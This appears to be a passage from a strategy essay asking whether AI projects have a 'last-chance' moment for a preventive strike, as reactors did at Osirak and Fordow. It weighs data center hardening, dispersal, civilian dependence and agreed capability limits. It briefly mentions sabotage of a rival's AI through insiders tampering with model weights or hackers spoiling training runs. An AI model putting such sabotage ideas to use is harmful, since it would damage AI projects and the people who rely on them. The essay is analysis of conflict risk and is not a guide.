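Burying the most advanced sites looks unattractive for now. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that putting a leading project's data centers deep underground would raise its total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and that enlarging a buried site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. The record for the largest site is doubling every seven months, or growing tenfold in about 23 months, so at this rate a site buried today would fall well behind within two years unless its owners dug another. Iran did not face this problem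 at Fordow, because a centrifuge hall that can make uranium for a bomb does not become obsolete when someone else builds a larger one.

Dispersing computing across sites is easier to begin. China switched on a computing network linking 40 cities on 3 December 2025, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by Introl, which installs data center equipment. The operators claim the network is 98% as efficient as a single data center. If that figure holds for training the largest models, an attacker would have to hit many sites or cut the fiber between them. A demonstration on smaller jobs would not show whether the most demanding runs could work this way, and the American trend is toward larger single sites.

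The switch-on happened on a specific date, but it did not end the chance to strike overnight, because a country can keep adding cities to a network for years. Dispersal also protects whatever the project produces without bringing the project nearer to a dangerous capability, so a government that struck because of dispersal alone would be attacking before it knew what was being protected. Barak accepted that argument for striking Fordow because Iran was already enriching uranium there.

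### Whether anything resembles fallout

Bombing a data center does not contaminate the surrounding area. Fire and smoke may endanger people nearby, but the danger is not much greater once the site is running than when its equipment has just arrived. The nearest equivalent to fallout is the harm to people who depend on the computers, who are often far from the explosion.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 disrupted banks and payments. Kahn (2026) observed in Fortune that "the cloud" runs in physical buildings that a drone can hit. Such strikes would do more harm if they cut off hospitals or emergency services with no backup elsewhere than if they cut off food delivery.

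The harm is easier to limit than fallout, because Amazon could help customers move their work to other regions, while contaminated farmland can't be moved. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers sites that train models and sites that serve customers, and some do both. A site used only for training might shut down without causing any payments to fail, whereas a running reactor is dangerous whoever owns it. An army's reliance on a site can increase both the retaliation an attacker should expect and the military value of destroying it.

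Dependence also grows with each new customer, and this gradual growth makes it a poor deadline. In the worked example, suppose the rival has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, so that never striking means an average loss of about 33. A strike today would do the attacker harm of 20, and that harm grows by 15% a year as more civilians rely on the site. It reaches 33 after about 3.7 years, and from then on striking is no better than never striking. If the attacker has underestimated the harm by 10%, the true date is eight months earlier. By contrast, when a reactor starts, the expected harm jumps from 20 to 40 in a day, so a 10% error does not move the date.

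The attacker in this example also has no reason to wait for the last date. Because the harm grows faster than 11% a year, every month of delay makes matters worse, and the attacker does best to attack at once. Gradual dependence can therefore explain why a state might want to strike early, but not why it would choose a particular year.

A government could deliberately create a sudden jump by moving hospital records or a national payment system into the same buildings as its most advanced AI project. Elliott Abrams imagined Assad doing something similar in Syria by putting a kindergarten beside the reactor. An attacker that learned of such a plan would have something close to a fallout deadline, even though the project itself had not advanced.

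### How the candidates compare

The first row of the table is the reactor, for comparison.

| Moment | Single event? | Can outsiders date it in advance? | Is a strike much worse afterward? | Does it lead to the feared capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fueling Osirak | Yes | To within about two months | Yes, because of fallout | Begin assumed so; estimates varied widely |
| Delivery of advanced chips | No, many shipments | The exporting country can | Somewhat, once the chips are in many places | Not by itself |
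| Powering up a large data center | Partly, one building at a time | Yes, roughly | No, a later strike may achieve more | Not by itself |
| Start of a large training run | Yes | Rarely | No | Only if the model turns out as feared |
| Finished weights | Yes, for each model | Rarely | Yes, because copies survive | Depends on the model |
| Theft or open release of weights | Yes | Theft no, release sometimes | Yes, but the motive may weaken | Gives it to others, if the model has it |
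| AI doing most AI research | No, a rising share | No | Not on any particular day | More directly than the other steps |
| Dispersal or hardening | Mostly gradual | Partly, from construction | Yes | No, it protects the project |
| Civilian and military reliance | No | No | Yes, but gradually | No |

The most visible moments in an AI project are the least important. Satellites can date the start of a data center, but that start neither makes a strike more harmful nor leads directly to a dangerous model. The automation of research matters most to a rival but is the hardest moment to date. The completion of a model's weights is most like a reactor's last-chance moment, because it is a single event after which a strike is much less effective, but a rival would usually learn of it too late.

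### The closer parallel with Iran in 2025

Automated research is more like uranium enrichment than like the start of a reactor. John Ratcliffe said Iran was one yard from scoring, and a hawkish adviser could say the same of a company that "may imminently meet" its own threshold. But before they could threaten anyone, Iran still had to build a device, and an AI developer would still have to turn faster research into military power.

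Even so, the attackers knew far more about Iran, where inspectors regularly reported the size of the uranium stock, than METR could learn about Anthropic's speed-up with access to company data. If those reports did not produce a deadline, a share graded by the company's own AI is unlikely to.

The date of the strikes on Iran depended more on military opportunity and the American negotiating timetable than on the state of the nuclear program. A state that had decided to sabotage a rival's AI project might likewise choose its moment for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a war over Taiwan or the collapse of talks.

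Secret access to a rival's computers could itself create a favorable window for sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes insiders tampering with weights and hackers quietly spoiling a training run. Such access lasts only until the defenders find it or replace the system. A government that expected to lose access next month would have a reason to act this month, whatever the state of the rival's AI. This is a real last chance for the attacker, but its timing depends on the attacker's own operation, and no one else would know it.

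By June 2025 Israel expected much weaker retaliation from Iran than it had a year earlier. But the United States and China each have nuclear weapons and large cyber forces, so even the most favorable moment for one to strike the other's AI projects might not be favorable enough.

### How a date could arise anyway

Israel struck al-Kibar within months of discovering the reactor there, though it had been under construction for years. An intelligence service might similarly find a secret AI project that was much further along than anyone had thought. Much of the world's AI computing power is not publicly mapped. In September 2026, Epoch AI's map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total, although governments may know more. Discovery alone may not prompt a quick strike, since Fordow was exposed in 2009 and not struck for almost sixteen years. A discovery would be most dangerous if it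 came with a reason to hurry, such as news that the developer was about to copy its weights to other countries.

A leak or rumor could do the same on much weaker evidence. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现"递归自我改进"突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) describes the wide debate set off in September 2026 by an unconfirmed story that Google DeepMind was close to AI that improves itself. The story spread as industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, which made it look more credible. No government is known to have treated it as a reason to act. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a single spy report was wrong three times out of four, and a market rumor should count for less.

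Another possible last-chance moment is a dramatic demonstration, such as an AI system disabling a well-defended military network, which could give leaders a date that everyone remembers. But a demonstration would show that the capability already exists, and the United States did not bomb China after its 1964 nuclear test or North Korea after its 2006 test. DeepSeek's release surprised Washington in 2025 but did not lead to an attack. A demonstration might still start a race to strike before the next, stronger system arrives, particularly if the first had shown that a short lead was enough to win.

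Governments or companies could also create a milestone by agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor AI. His main measure was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied the following month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's own figures and offered to cooperate, but warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay under the limit and still build a much more capable system.

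An agreed limit on loss would be a conventional mark on a continuous scale, much like the 20% line for highly enriched uranium. The developer would be the first to know that it had crossed the limit, and could keep quiet unless outside evaluators were watching. Anthropic says it plans to give several independent teams access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If these teams reported a violation, a rival government would have a public date to cite, even if it had already decided when to strike. Israel had such a date in the IAEA board's vote the day before it attacked Iran.
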